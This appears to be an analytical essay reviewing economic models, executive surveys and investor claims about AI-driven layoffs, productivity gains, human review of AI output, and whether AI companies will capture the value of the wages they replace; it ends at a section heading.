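There is little sign of the trap in the data so far. US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not a current crisis. Evidence of the trap would be profits falling across an industry during mass layoffs. The rise in Block's gross profit after its job cut doesn't count against the model, because under the model a firm that automates before its rivals should gain.

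The model proves that firms can make a harmful choice even with full knowledge. But those firms also know exactly how much AI will save them, so the model doesn't prove that knowledge is useless to executives in general. Suppose the AI in the example makes mistakes that cost $35,000 a year to fix. The firm would then lose $7,000 by replacing the worker, and an executive who knew this would not do it. When many firms compete, an executive's decision to lay off workers may depend on beliefs about what the tools can do and almost not at all on beliefs about the national economy. AI companies racing each other may face a similar trap over safety, although how much they think they would gain by winning also depends on their beliefs.

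For legislators, beliefs about the whole economy matter much more. Whether to tax automation depends on whether lost wages reduce total demand, and a legislator who is wrong about this may tax automation that does no harm or fail to act when it does. If the model is right, a legislator who votes for a basic income expecting it to slow layoffs is also mistaken. Legislators' mistaken beliefs can therefore allow an incentive problem among firms to persist.

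### When expectations decide the outcome

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, show that beliefs can matter to firms too. In their model, local service businesses such as law offices and design studios all have the same AI. Some businesses keep a full team of specialists to work with it, so they have a fixed salary bill but earn more on each dollar of sales. Others let AI replace part of the team and pay the AI supplier for each use, so more of each sales dollar leaves the region.

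Suppose a studio with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and spends $500,000 on salaries. If it automates, it keeps 70 cents and spends $300,000. With sales of $1.2 million, it earns $580,000 with the full team and $540,000 if it automates. With sales of $800,000, it earns $220,000 with the team and $260,000 if it automates. Sales depend on what other local employers do, because their staff are customers. Sales are high if the others keep their teams and low if they automate, so the studio earns more by doing the same as they do. Either outcome is self-sustaining, but every firm earns more when all of them keep their teams.

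Firms reorganise at different times, so each has to guess where the market is heading. Over a range of starting points, firms automate if they expect demand to shrink and rebuild their teams if they expect it to grow. We can't predict which will happen from incentives alone. But if everyone expects the market to shrink, it does, so the belief that leads to the worse outcome isn't mistaken. Persuading a single executive to be more hopeful wouldn't help, because the only firm to rebuild its team would lose money. In an economy like this, Jack Dorsey's prediction that most companies would soon make cuts like Block's could help cause those cuts.

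When automation is a dominant strategy, the tax has to stay for as long as displaced workers go without part of their income. In Banerjee and Wang's model, it is enough for automated firms to make a temporary payment to firms that keep their teams, until the lost teams are back. They also find that if too few teams survive, rebuilding them costs more than it is worth, even to a planner who counts all the benefits. The loss is then permanent, which makes the fourth premise more plausible for job cuts of this kind.

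The two models probably suit different industries. Expectations matter more where clients will pay extra for human involvement, as they may for legal advice. The trap fits better where AI does the same job for less, as in much of customer support. Which model fits an industry could also change as AI improves.

### Beliefs as excuses

A more sweeping objection is that decision-makers' economic claims are mostly excuses for what they already want. a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* dismisses fears of mass job loss as the lump-of-labour fallacy "with updated branding". a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so this conclusion suits it. A cynic would add that if someone refuted the argument, a16z would find another. People tend to believe what suits them, and the objection is surely right about some decision-makers.

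But two owners who both want more profit can take opposite political positions if they hold different beliefs about the economy. An owner who accepts the argument of *The AI Layoff Trap* should lobby for a tax on automation, provided that the revenue goes back to the firms in equal shares, because the tax would raise profits. An owner who thinks new demand will replace the demand that layoffs destroy should lobby against the same tax.

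An excuse also works only if its audience believes it. Crediting AI with a job cut pleases investors because they think such cuts signal higher profits. If they are wrong, correcting them would remove the executive's reason to credit AI.

A belief can also have real effects even if it began as an excuse, because the people who spread it can't fully control how others act on it. *The Political Economy of Ideas* (Mukand and Rodrik, 2018) models politics as a contest in which people promote stories about how the world works, and finds that these stories can later hurt the interests of those who promoted them. For example, an AI company might tell investors that its products will soon do most jobs, and then find that legislators believed it and want to tax the company.

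### Three tests of whether a belief did the work

Records of what people did with their own money are the best evidence of what they believed at the time. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used such records to test whether the mid-level managers who traded and packaged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis had seen the crash coming. They took names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and looked up those people's own home purchases and sales. Managers who expected a crash should have sold, or at least avoided buying more property. Instead, the managers in the sample bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones during the boom of 2004–06. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of two comparison groups, lawyers outside property law and stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders.

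This is good evidence that most of the managers didn't foresee a general crash. It is weaker evidence about their view of the riskiest mortgages, because they didn't take out that kind themselves. They may also have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against housing shares. For AI, comparable evidence would be an executive's personal investments, or internal forecasts written before anyone needed to justify a decision.

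**What did similar people with different beliefs do?** Suppose two executives have the same tools, competitors and pay, but one expects AI to handle a whole job and the other expects it to handle only half. If they cut the same number of staff, the belief probably made no difference. Cheng and colleagues compared mortgage managers with people in other jobs to find out what the managers believed, so their study doesn't provide this test. A manager who foresaw the crash might have sold the family home but kept packaging mortgages. The test is also hard to run fairly, because people who doubt a strategy often leave the firms that pursue it.

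**Does self-interest alone predict the choice?** The test is whether a person with a correct economic model and the same stakes would have made the same choice. In the example with 20 firms, that person would also have replaced the worker, so the choice can be explained without a mistaken belief. Self-interest has to predict the particular choice, because almost any decision can be made to look self-interested in hindsight. It predicts careless lending before 2008 fairly well, since Cheng and colleagues cite ample evidence that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans on. But it poorly predicts the managers' decision to put their own money into houses just before prices fell.

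Even when self-interest predicts a choice, a mistaken belief may have contributed. Cheng and colleagues point out that a lender with little reason to check borrowers has even less if it expects house prices never to fall. Correcting only the belief or only the incentive would have prevented the careless lending if both were needed to cause it, but not if each was enough on its own.

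## What executives believe about AI, productivity and jobs

Executives probably answer a central bank's survey more candidly than they speak in public, because they have less reason to please investors. In the two best surveys of this kind, from the winter of 2025–26, most executives thought AI had changed little at their firms so far and expected modest changes over the next few years.

### Two surveys run with central banks

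*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the panels in the first three countries, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. Executives reported how adopting AI had changed their firm's number of employees and sales per employee over the past three years, and what changes they expected over the next three. They chose from five answers, ranging from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%.

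Although 69% of the firms used AI, over 90% of executives reported no effect on employment and 89% reported none on productivity. They forecast larger effects. The researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees, who expected AI to create jobs at their firms.

| Expected effect of AI on own firm over three years | Executives, four countries | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|---|
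| Sales per employee | +1.4% | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Number of employees | −0.7% | −1.2% | +0.5% |

These employees were all American, so the fair comparison is with American executives, and the gap on jobs is then 1.7 percentage points. The executives are probably better informed, because they set the hiring plans. British firms that expected AI to reduce their staff thought that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which employees may not notice.

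An executive who expects AI to shrink the firm's own staff isn't relying on the lump-of-labour belief. A politician who added up the survey answers to predict national unemployment would be, because the survey leaves out jobs at new firms and the extra spending that higher productivity could support.

The averages also depend on how the researchers turned answers into numbers. They counted every expected fall of more than 5% as a 7.5% fall, even if a firm planned a 40% cut like Block's. About 8% of firms expected a fall of more than 5%. If each of those firms expected to cut a fifth of its staff, the average would be about −1.7% instead of −0.7%.

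Yotzov and colleagues defend the AI forecasts by pointing to the panels' record on sales. In the American and British panels, firms that expected 10 points more sales growth than others over the coming year went on to grow about 5 points more. The sales forecasts were therefore informative, but they exaggerated the differences between firms. They also covered ordinary business a year ahead, which is easier to predict than the effects of a new technology over three years.

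In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to about 750 American finance chiefs. Most of the answers came between 11 November and 16 December 2025 from a panel run by Duke University and two regional branches of the Federal Reserve. The finance chiefs estimated how much AI had raised output per worker. They also estimated its effects on revenue and headcount. Subtracting the headcount effect from the revenue effect gives a second measure of productivity, the implied gain in revenue per worker.

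The two measures should roughly agree, but they didn't. For 2025, the finance chiefs reported an average gain of 1.8%, while their other answers implied 0.6%. For 2026, they expected 3.0%, with an implied gain of 1.8%. Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a delay, because a firm works faster or better first and earns more later. The implied gain for 2026 matches the reported gain for 2025, as it would if revenue lagged by a year. But the implied gain for 2026 is based on forecasts by the same people, who may overestimate what AI does for them, as people did in the earlier studies METR drew on. If the implied gain for 2026 turns out to be 0.6% again, the delay explanation will be much less convincing.

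Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller firms expected it to increase theirs slightly. Large firms have more people doing the same narrow task, so they have more to gain from automating it. Weighted to represent the whole economy, the answers imply a loss of 0.4% of jobs, or about 502,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 78,000 to 925,000.

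Fortune's *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) compared the 502,000 with the 55,000 layoffs that employers had attributed to AI in 2025. The survey doesn't predict a ninefold rise in layoffs, because the two figures measure different things. The 502,000 is a net fall in employment, which firms can achieve by not replacing people who leave, while the 55,000 counts announced dismissals.

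The two surveys support each other less than they seem to, because the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helped run both. Both also rely on forecasts by executives, many of whom had little experience with AI. Those in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Why other polls look so much more dramatic

Consultancies and training companies have published far more alarming numbers. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026), in Harvard Business Review, reports on a survey of 1,006 executives. The research firm Gartner (2026) also published a poll, as did the consultancy Mercer, in Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), and Oliver Wyman's think tank with the New York Stock Exchange, in *CEOs Convert Disruption Into Competitive Advantage* (2026). The numbers in McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026*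 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), fall somewhere in between.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 26% expect AI to reduce their staff within three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues | About 750 US finance chiefs | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 44% name some role that AI will replace |
| Davenport and Srinivasan | 1,006 executives | Published Jan 2026 | 60% have cut staff in anticipation of AI |
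| Gartner | 350 executives at large firms | Jul–Sep 2025 | About 80% report workforce reductions |
| Marsh | 825 executives | Sep–Oct 2025 | 99% expect at least some headcount reduction within two years |
| Oliver Wyman | 415 chief executives | Published Apr 2026 | 43% plan to give junior hiring a lower priority |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels | May–Jun 2026 | 39% expect AI to reduce their staff within a year |

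Wording accounts for much of the difference. A company that drops one clerical post and adds two engineers has made "at least some headcount reduction", so its chief executive is among Mercer's 99%. The same chief executive would tell a central bank that AI had increased the number of employees. NDTV reported Mercer's result under the headline *99% of CEOs expect AI to lead to job losses*. Mercer's own announcement, *Investors say companies combining human and AI capabilities gain a competitive advantage* (2026), emphasised retraining, reporting that 65% of executives expected AI to lead them to redeploy or reskill between 11% and 30% of their workforce.

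Davenport and Srinivasan's 60% is harder to reconcile with the 90% of executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment, though an executive could truthfully give both answers. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the effects of *adopting* AI, and a firm that cuts jobs because it expects AI to improve hasn't yet adopted the improved AI.

A widely repeated claim from the survey is wrong on the survey's own numbers. The Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) says that thirty times as many companies have cut jobs in anticipation of AI as because of its actual use. That ratio compares the 60% who made cuts of any size in anticipation with the 2% who made large cuts because of actual use. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* splits the 60% into 39% who made low-to-moderate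 cuts and 21% who made large ones. Comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of about ten, which is still striking if the executives reported their reasons accurately.

Gartner's sample also matters, because it included only companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were already testing or using some form of automation, not all of it AI. Such companies cut jobs somewhere in most years. The average reduction was between 1% and 15%, according to CIO (2026), and Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin described the cuts as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts" (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*).

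Some polls may also include people who aren't executives. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups were impostors. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta checks who its respondents are and doesn't pay them, while Mercer collected its answers online through an outside provider. This is a reason to trust the central banks' panels more, though it doesn't show that Mercer's respondents were fake.

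Sponsors probably influence the questions and headlines more than the answers. Scaled Agile, which announced the thirty-times figure, sells training, and its announcement stresses that companies which train their staff get more from AI. Gartner advises the executives it surveys. Aalto University's *SWAI Seminar April 2026* (2026) compares industry reports with academic research, and rates the academic work as more transparent and rigorous but slow and narrow. Slowness is a serious drawback in a field that changes every few months, so the industry polls are still worth reading for trends within a single survey.

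### Counting payroll savings as the whole gain

Suppose a manager replaces a clerk who costs $60,000 a year with software that costs $10,000, and records a $50,000 gain. That calculation omits the value of any work the clerk did that the software doesn't do. It also omits what the firm could have earned by keeping the clerk and using the software to serve more customers.

Most finance chiefs don't seem to invest in AI mainly to cut labour costs. Baslandze and colleagues asked them to rate reasons for investing on a scale from 0 to 4, and lower labour costs scored 2.0, compared with 2.9 for more efficient production. Large firms gave labour costs more weight than small ones did. Among the investing firms, those that considered new or better products a very important reason expected AI to add about 1.2 percentage points more to revenue per worker in 2026 than those that didn't. For reaching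 and serving customers, the difference was 1.1 points. Wanting to cut labour costs had no reliable link with the expected gain, even though cutting staff raises revenue per worker if sales hold up. These are correlations, and firms with good products to develop may have done well anyway.

Gartner found that companies with high returns from automation had cut jobs about as often as companies with low or negative returns. Poitevin concluded that workforce reductions "do not create return", which goes further than the data support. A company disappointed by its AI may cut staff to recover the money it spent, which would hide any benefit other companies got from their cuts. Cutting 2% of the staff could also make little difference to returns.

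*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study with more direct evidence on outcomes. Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years, along with millions of employee reviews. When a company announced AI layoffs, its share price barely moved on average. In more than half of cases it fell or stayed almost flat, so the 20% jump in Block's share price was unusual.

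This matters for the suspicion that executives blame AI for layoffs to please investors. In a Resume.org poll reported in NJBIA's *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs*, 59% of hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money trouble. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* attributes 79% of supposed AI layoffs to other causes and says the stock market rewards companies for blaming AI. If Ma is right, the reward is usually small or absent, and executives who count on it are mistaken about investors. However, blaming AI may still be better for the share price than admitting that sales are weak.

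Ma also found that employees' comments about AI became much more negative after AI layoffs, and that firms where employees viewed AI more favourably were more productive. Managers' optimism about AI had no significant link with productivity. Ma calls the layoffs self-defeating because they make the remaining staff resist the tools. That is plausible, but bad tools could also explain the link between employees' views and productivity, by making employees resentful and firms unproductive.

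### Cutting staff before AI can do the work

McKinsey's survey is the best test of whether executives and their colleagues expect job cuts too soon, because it collected forecasts in the summer of 2025 and results a year later. At firms that used AI, 32% of respondents had expected it to reduce their workforce within the year, but only 14% reported that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who took part in both years. Respondents also overestimated how fast AI would add jobs, since 13% had expected it to increase their workforce and 8% reported that it had. They haven't become more cautious, and 39% now expect reductions in the coming year.

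A firm that acts on such a forecast may have to reverse course. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* cites Careerminds research in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Some admitted that the tools had needed more human help than they expected. Hoque, Davenport and Scade write in *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* that early layoffs exposed gaps in organisations' knowledge. According to The State of Brand, Gartner predicted in February 2026 that half of the companies blaming AI for job cuts would rehire under new job titles by 2027.

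Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a reversal, but the popular version of the story is doubtful. According to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026), Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. A columnist in The Daily Reporter (2026) wrote instead that Klarna cut 700 customer service jobs, saw quality fall and started hiring again. Klarna's figure estimates how much work the assistant handled, and doesn't mean that the company dismissed 700 people. Some new hiring wouldn't show that the assistant was a failure either, since a company can profitably automate most enquiries and still need more people for the difficult ones.

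AI-driven job cuts appear less drastic across customer service as a whole than in the best-known cases. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI had helped reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. But in a Gartner (2026) survey of 321 customer service leaders, 31% had laid off front-line staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027, while 85% were giving human agents more responsibilities.

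### The case for acting early

Most of this evidence concerns models that are now old. Gartner surveyed executives in the quarter when OpenAI released GPT-5, and Mercer ran its survey around the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The four-country survey and the survey of finance chiefs began in November 2025, the month when Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so hardly any respondents could have used those models at work. Davenport and Srinivasan published in January 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model by the time of McKinsey's 2026 survey, but respondents were describing a year in which they had mostly used earlier models.

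A job cut that looked premature in 2025 could therefore turn out to be right. Reorganising a large company takes a year or more, so an executive who waits until AI can do the whole job will finish late. McKinsey's respondents were wrong about what would happen in one year, but that doesn't show they are wrong about a three-year period. The 60% of executives in the four-country survey who expected AI to have no effect on their productivity by about the end of 2028 may be making the larger error. They are assuming that either AI will improve slowly or their firms will find no use for it.

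This defence works better for hiring freezes than for dismissals. If a firm dismisses a worker a year before AI can do the job, it goes without the work for that year. Deciding not to hire a trainee can make sense before AI can do the job, because the benefits of training come later. Suppose a trainee costs the firm $50,000 more than their work is worth in the first year, then brings in $40,000 more than their pay in each of the next three years. The firm gains $70,000 if it keeps the trainee for all four years, but loses $50,000 if AI takes over the job after one. It should hire only if the chance of AI taking over that soon is below 58%. An executive who puts the chance at 70% will not hire, which costs the firm $34,000 on average if the true chance is 30%.

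When executives hire fewer juniors because of what they believe about AI, a wrong belief would do real damage. Such choices seem to be becoming more common. In Oliver Wyman's survey, 43% of chief executives planned to give junior hiring a lower priority, up from 17% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who said that returns on AI had met or exceeded their expectations fell from 38% to 27%, and 53% thought it was too early to judge. At the companies furthest ahead with AI, 24% of chief executives planned to hire more juniors. That makes it less likely that experience with AI discourages companies from hiring juniors, although these companies may just be growing faster.

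Firms also have an incentive to train too few people, even when their forecasts are correct. A trained worker can leave for a competitor, and the firm that paid for the training then loses some of the benefit. Mistaken forecasts make the shortage of trained workers worse, and the harm is greatest if AI still needs experienced people to supervise it.

### Taking faster tasks for higher output

Employees and executives agree that AI speeds up their own work. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of those who used AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive. Randomised trials by Cui, Demirer and others, which Baslandze and colleagues review, also found that software developers completed significantly more tasks with AI, though the results varied greatly. But only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, even though more companies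 were using it widely. About 6% both attributed at least 5% of profits to AI and called its effect significant.

An executive who hears that staff are 30% faster and budgets for 30% more output will usually get less than that, for the same reason that faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor. The time saved may also go into work that customers don't pay for. Confusing speed with output probably explains part of the gap between the gains finance chiefs reported and those implied by their revenue figures.

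Flat profits are nevertheless weak evidence that AI has failed to raise output. Competition may have forced firms to pass the gain on to customers, or the cost of running AI may have offset it. One in five of McKinsey's respondents reported that operating costs had limited AI's use at their organisation. The 37% is also only the share of people who saw any effect, so it would stay the same if the typical effect doubled. An executive who has seen no extra profit would learn more by checking whether the firm delivers more to customers with the same staff.

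### Human checks in successful deployments

Surveys reveal little about how companies make AI work. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (2026), by Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, examines 51 successful deployments. It draws on interviews with executives and project leaders at 41 organisations in seven countries, according to MCPBundles' *Stanford Studied 51 Successful Enterprise AI Deployments*. In 77% of cases, the hardest problems were things like poor data, redesigning the process and getting people to change how they worked. According to AI Native Landscape, a website that summarises the study, 61% of the organisations had already had at least one AI project fail. These findings fit how slowly companies adjusted to earlier technologies, and they suggest that an executive who budgets only for the software has left out most of the work.

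In deployments where a person approved everything the AI produced, productivity rose by 30%. Where the AI did most of the work and people reviewed only the exceptions, the gains were significantly higher, as the summary by Manthan also reports. This is the finding most relevant to safety, because an executive could easily take it as a reason to stop checking the AI's work.

That would be a mistake. Companies are likely to require approval where errors are expensive and to relax it where the work is routine, so the difference may be partly due to the tasks. The study also covers only successes, which leaves out any company where light oversight ended in disaster. Suppose a firm processes 100,000 payments a year and pays $3 to have a person check each one. If people check only the 10% that the AI flags, the firm saves $270,000 a year. But suppose also that one payment in a million contains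 a $5 million error that a person would have caught and the AI doesn't flag. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, almost twice the saving. Yet in about nine years out of ten no such error occurs, and an interviewer who visited in one of those years would record a success.

People who approve thousands of correct AI outputs may stop reading them, so checking everything isn't always safer. Reviewing only the cases the AI flags can work better if it flags the right ones and someone also checks a random sample of the rest. Among companies McKinsey studied, the most successful were more likely than others to have worked out how and when a person must check AI's output, so careful oversight and good returns can go together.

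Executives may still see the people who insist on such checks as an obstacle. Resistance came from legal, personnel, risk and compliance departments in 35% of the Stanford cases, and from front-line workers in 23%. Some of that resistance is surely habit, but these departments also exist to prevent rare and costly failures, and productivity measures don't capture the value of preventing them. An executive who judges AI by productivity alone may therefore remove a safeguard and believe that the evidence supports removing it.

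## What investors believe about who will capture the gains from AI

An executive who replaces staff with AI counts the saved wages as the firm's gain. Some investors expect that money to go to the company that makes the AI. The strongest form of their belief is that whoever builds a system able to do white-collar work will collect close to the wages it replaces. Graylin (2026) estimates in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an opinion essay that argues against this belief, that white-collar workers earn about $30 trillion a year worldwide. If the belief were right, almost any amount of borrowing to build such a system first would look sensible.

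### What a seller of AI can charge

Suppose firms pay workers $100 billion a year for a set of tasks, and AI that does the tasks equally well costs $10 billion a year to provide. The only seller of this AI can charge just under $100 billion, because the firms' only alternative is to keep paying the workers. If several companies sell equally good AI, they undercut each other until the price is close to $10 billion, and the firms keep the difference.

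| Situation | Highest price the seller can charge | Sellers' profit | Customers' saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, wages unchanged | $100 billion | $90 billion | $0 |
| One seller, wages fall by 40% | $60 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| One seller has a better model than its rivals | $25 billion | $15 billion | $75 billion |
| Several equally good sellers | $10 billion | $0 | $90 billion |

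In the second row, displaced workers offer to do their old jobs for 40% less. Customers can then pay people $60 billion to do the tasks, so even a sole seller of AI can't charge more. If wages fell by 90%, the seller would make no profit. An investor who estimates the potential gains by adding up today's salaries is therefore relying on wages that mass replacement would change. Wages might not fall nearly that much, since some workers would retire or find other jobs. AI could also be worth more than the wage bill if it did the work better or faster than people.

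The third row is probably closest to the present market. The best rival sells at cost, but its AI makes mistakes that customers pay $15 billion a year to fix. A leader whose AI avoids those mistakes can charge that much more. It earns this profit only while it stays ahead, and the amount depends on how much better its model is than the next best one, and hardly at all on the wages of the people it replaces.

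### Market sizes of $28.5 trillion and $30 trillion

SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, filed in May to sell shares to the public. It put its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion in the filing. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) explains that this is the revenue the company would make if it won every potential customer, and that it is only slightly less than the output of the US economy. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of the total, including $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

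Graylin argues that the $22.7 trillion must consist mostly of wages, because companies and consumers worldwide spend only $5–6 trillion on software and other information technology. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, instead trace the number to an intergovernmental body's estimate of the whole digital economy, which includes goods sold through Amazon and payments handled by Visa. The two numbers match exactly, even though SpaceX said it had left out China and Russia. If Cape Fear Advisors are right, SpaceX counted nearly all business done with the help of computers, rather than wages, as possible revenue for a seller of AI, which is no easier to defend.

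Anthropic's reported figure is better evidence of the belief about wages. In August, two months before the company published its filing, Dina's *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic would probably tell investors its market was worth over $30 trillion. According to Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market*, the figure is "closer to a payroll than a market" because the company reached it by counting the work itself, such as accounting, engineering and legal work.

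Both companies had shares to sell, and neither number is a forecast. SpaceX warned investors "not to place undue reliance" on its estimates. Investors can also buy the shares without believing such numbers. Before Anthropic's share sale, reports put its likely value at $2 trillion. At 20 times yearly profit, that value would require a profit of $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of $30 trillion. Graylin says that many heads of AI companies and their investors hold the stronger belief but mostly express it in private. Graylin has worked in the industry for 35 years and may well have heard them say so, but outsiders can't check how common the belief is. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an investor who also equated the market with the labour market but doubted that Anthropic could capture it while cheap open models were available.

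### Fund managers in November 2026

Professional investors have become more sceptical about spending on AI. Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers, who together manage $461 billion, between 6 and 12 November. The share who held more technology stocks than their benchmark was 12 percentage points larger than the share who held fewer. That gap had been 37 points in October, and the fall was the largest in any month since June 2006, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026).

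*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 52% of the managers surveyed expected at least one hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud-computing companies) to announce a cut in investment within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more. Asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38% chose the hyperscalers' bonds. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34% named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy, up from 23% a month earlier.

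Most fund managers didn't seem to think that the companies that make AI are sure to earn a fortune, but they hadn't left the market. More of them still favoured technology than avoided it, they held only 3.6% of their assets in cash, and just 3% predicted a recession. A manager may keep shares that look too expensive because clients will leave if rivals do better in the meantime, which would be an incentive problem rather than a mistaken belief.

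### Graylin's case against the windfall

Graylin accepts that AI could transform the economy, but denies that the first company to build AGI will collect the gains. The argument has five main premises:

1. **A company can be right about a technology and still lose its investors' money.** Cisco, which sold equipment for the internet, was worth about $555 billion in March 2000. Its shares then fell by at least 86%, and they didn't regain their peak until December 2025, although the internet grew much as optimists had predicted.
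2. **The firms that use AI keep the gains, and competition later passes them to consumers.** In the 51 deployments that Graylin studied with Pereira and Brynjolfsson, companies got very different results from the same technology, depending on how they organised the work.
3. **Cheap models will be good enough for most purposes.** AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. In May 2026, a million tokens of output cost $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but $0.87 from V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Graylin cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.
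4. **Customers switch easily.** In rankings from the coding tool Cursor, the top model changed nearly every month in 2025.
5. **Demand will level off while costs rise.** Energy use per person stopped growing in rich countries once people had what they needed, and Graylin expects the same of AI. Meanwhile, each new generation of models costs more to train.

If all five are true, AI companies will sell an ever cheaper product to customers who want only a limited amount of it, and will have to keep spending more to stay ahead.

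Some of these premises are weaker than they look. Cisco kept growing after the crash, so its history shows that investors can pay too much for a successful company, not that the company captured nothing. Energy use took many decades to level off, and nothing suggests that demand for AI is close to that point. A gap of 2.7% can also matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 92.3%. In a 20-step task, the better model makes no mistakes 36% of the time and the other only 20%. Customers may well pay much more for a model that finishes nearly twice as many jobs.

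### Evidence that profits could last

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence against Graylin so far. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that it rose from $197 million a quarter to about $16.9 billion in seven quarters. Graylin attributed the growth up to May, when annualized revenue was $44 billion, partly to a temporary frenzy. By the third quarter, annualized revenue was about $67 billion, even though customers could have bought far cheaper models. The revenue also came from many customers, with those outside the top five accounting for 79% of that quarter's total, according to Sacra.

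Revenue isn't the same as captured value, though. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for that quarter, or less than $2 billion of profit. A sole seller in the example above would have a margin of nearly 90%. Anthropic could be more profitable if it spent less on developing new models, but then it might lose its lead. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI during the quarter because its models were less impressive than before, which supports Graylin's claim that customers switch. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months.

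A shortage of computing capacity can keep prices high even when there are many sellers. Suppose there are only enough chips to do 60% of the tasks in the example. Customers have to pay people for the rest, so they bid up the price of AI until it is close to the wage. SpaceX expects such a shortage to continue. It puts US demand for computing in 2025 at 62 gigawatts, compared with a power supply of 49 gigawatts. SpaceX sells computing capacity, however, so it benefits if investors expect a shortage.

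The profit from a shortage goes to whoever owns the scarce resource, which may not be the company with the best model. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. At the full rate that is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's whole AI business. Shortages also end. Cape Fear Advisors cites data showing that the price of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, fell from about $8 an hour in early 2023 to $3.33 in late 2025. The arrival of newer chips explains some of the fall.

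The evidence for customer lock-in is weaker. A company that has spent a year redesigning its work around one supplier's tools may not want to do it again. But if the hard part is cleaning up data and changing how people work, as the Stanford study found, most of that effort would still be useful with another supplier's model.

A lead could also last if AI speeds up AI research, because the company with the best model would improve fastest. In Mowshowitz's reading, this is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Rivals are trying the same thing, so the plan isn't evidence that a lead would last.

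Graylin is probably right that AI's makers won't collect most of the wages they replace, but they could still make a large profit, because even 1% of $30 trillion is $300 billion a year. The realistic disagreement is about whether they will keep a fraction of 1% or several per cent. Companies have borrowed to build data centres as if that share were already known.

### How expecting too much profit becomes dangerous

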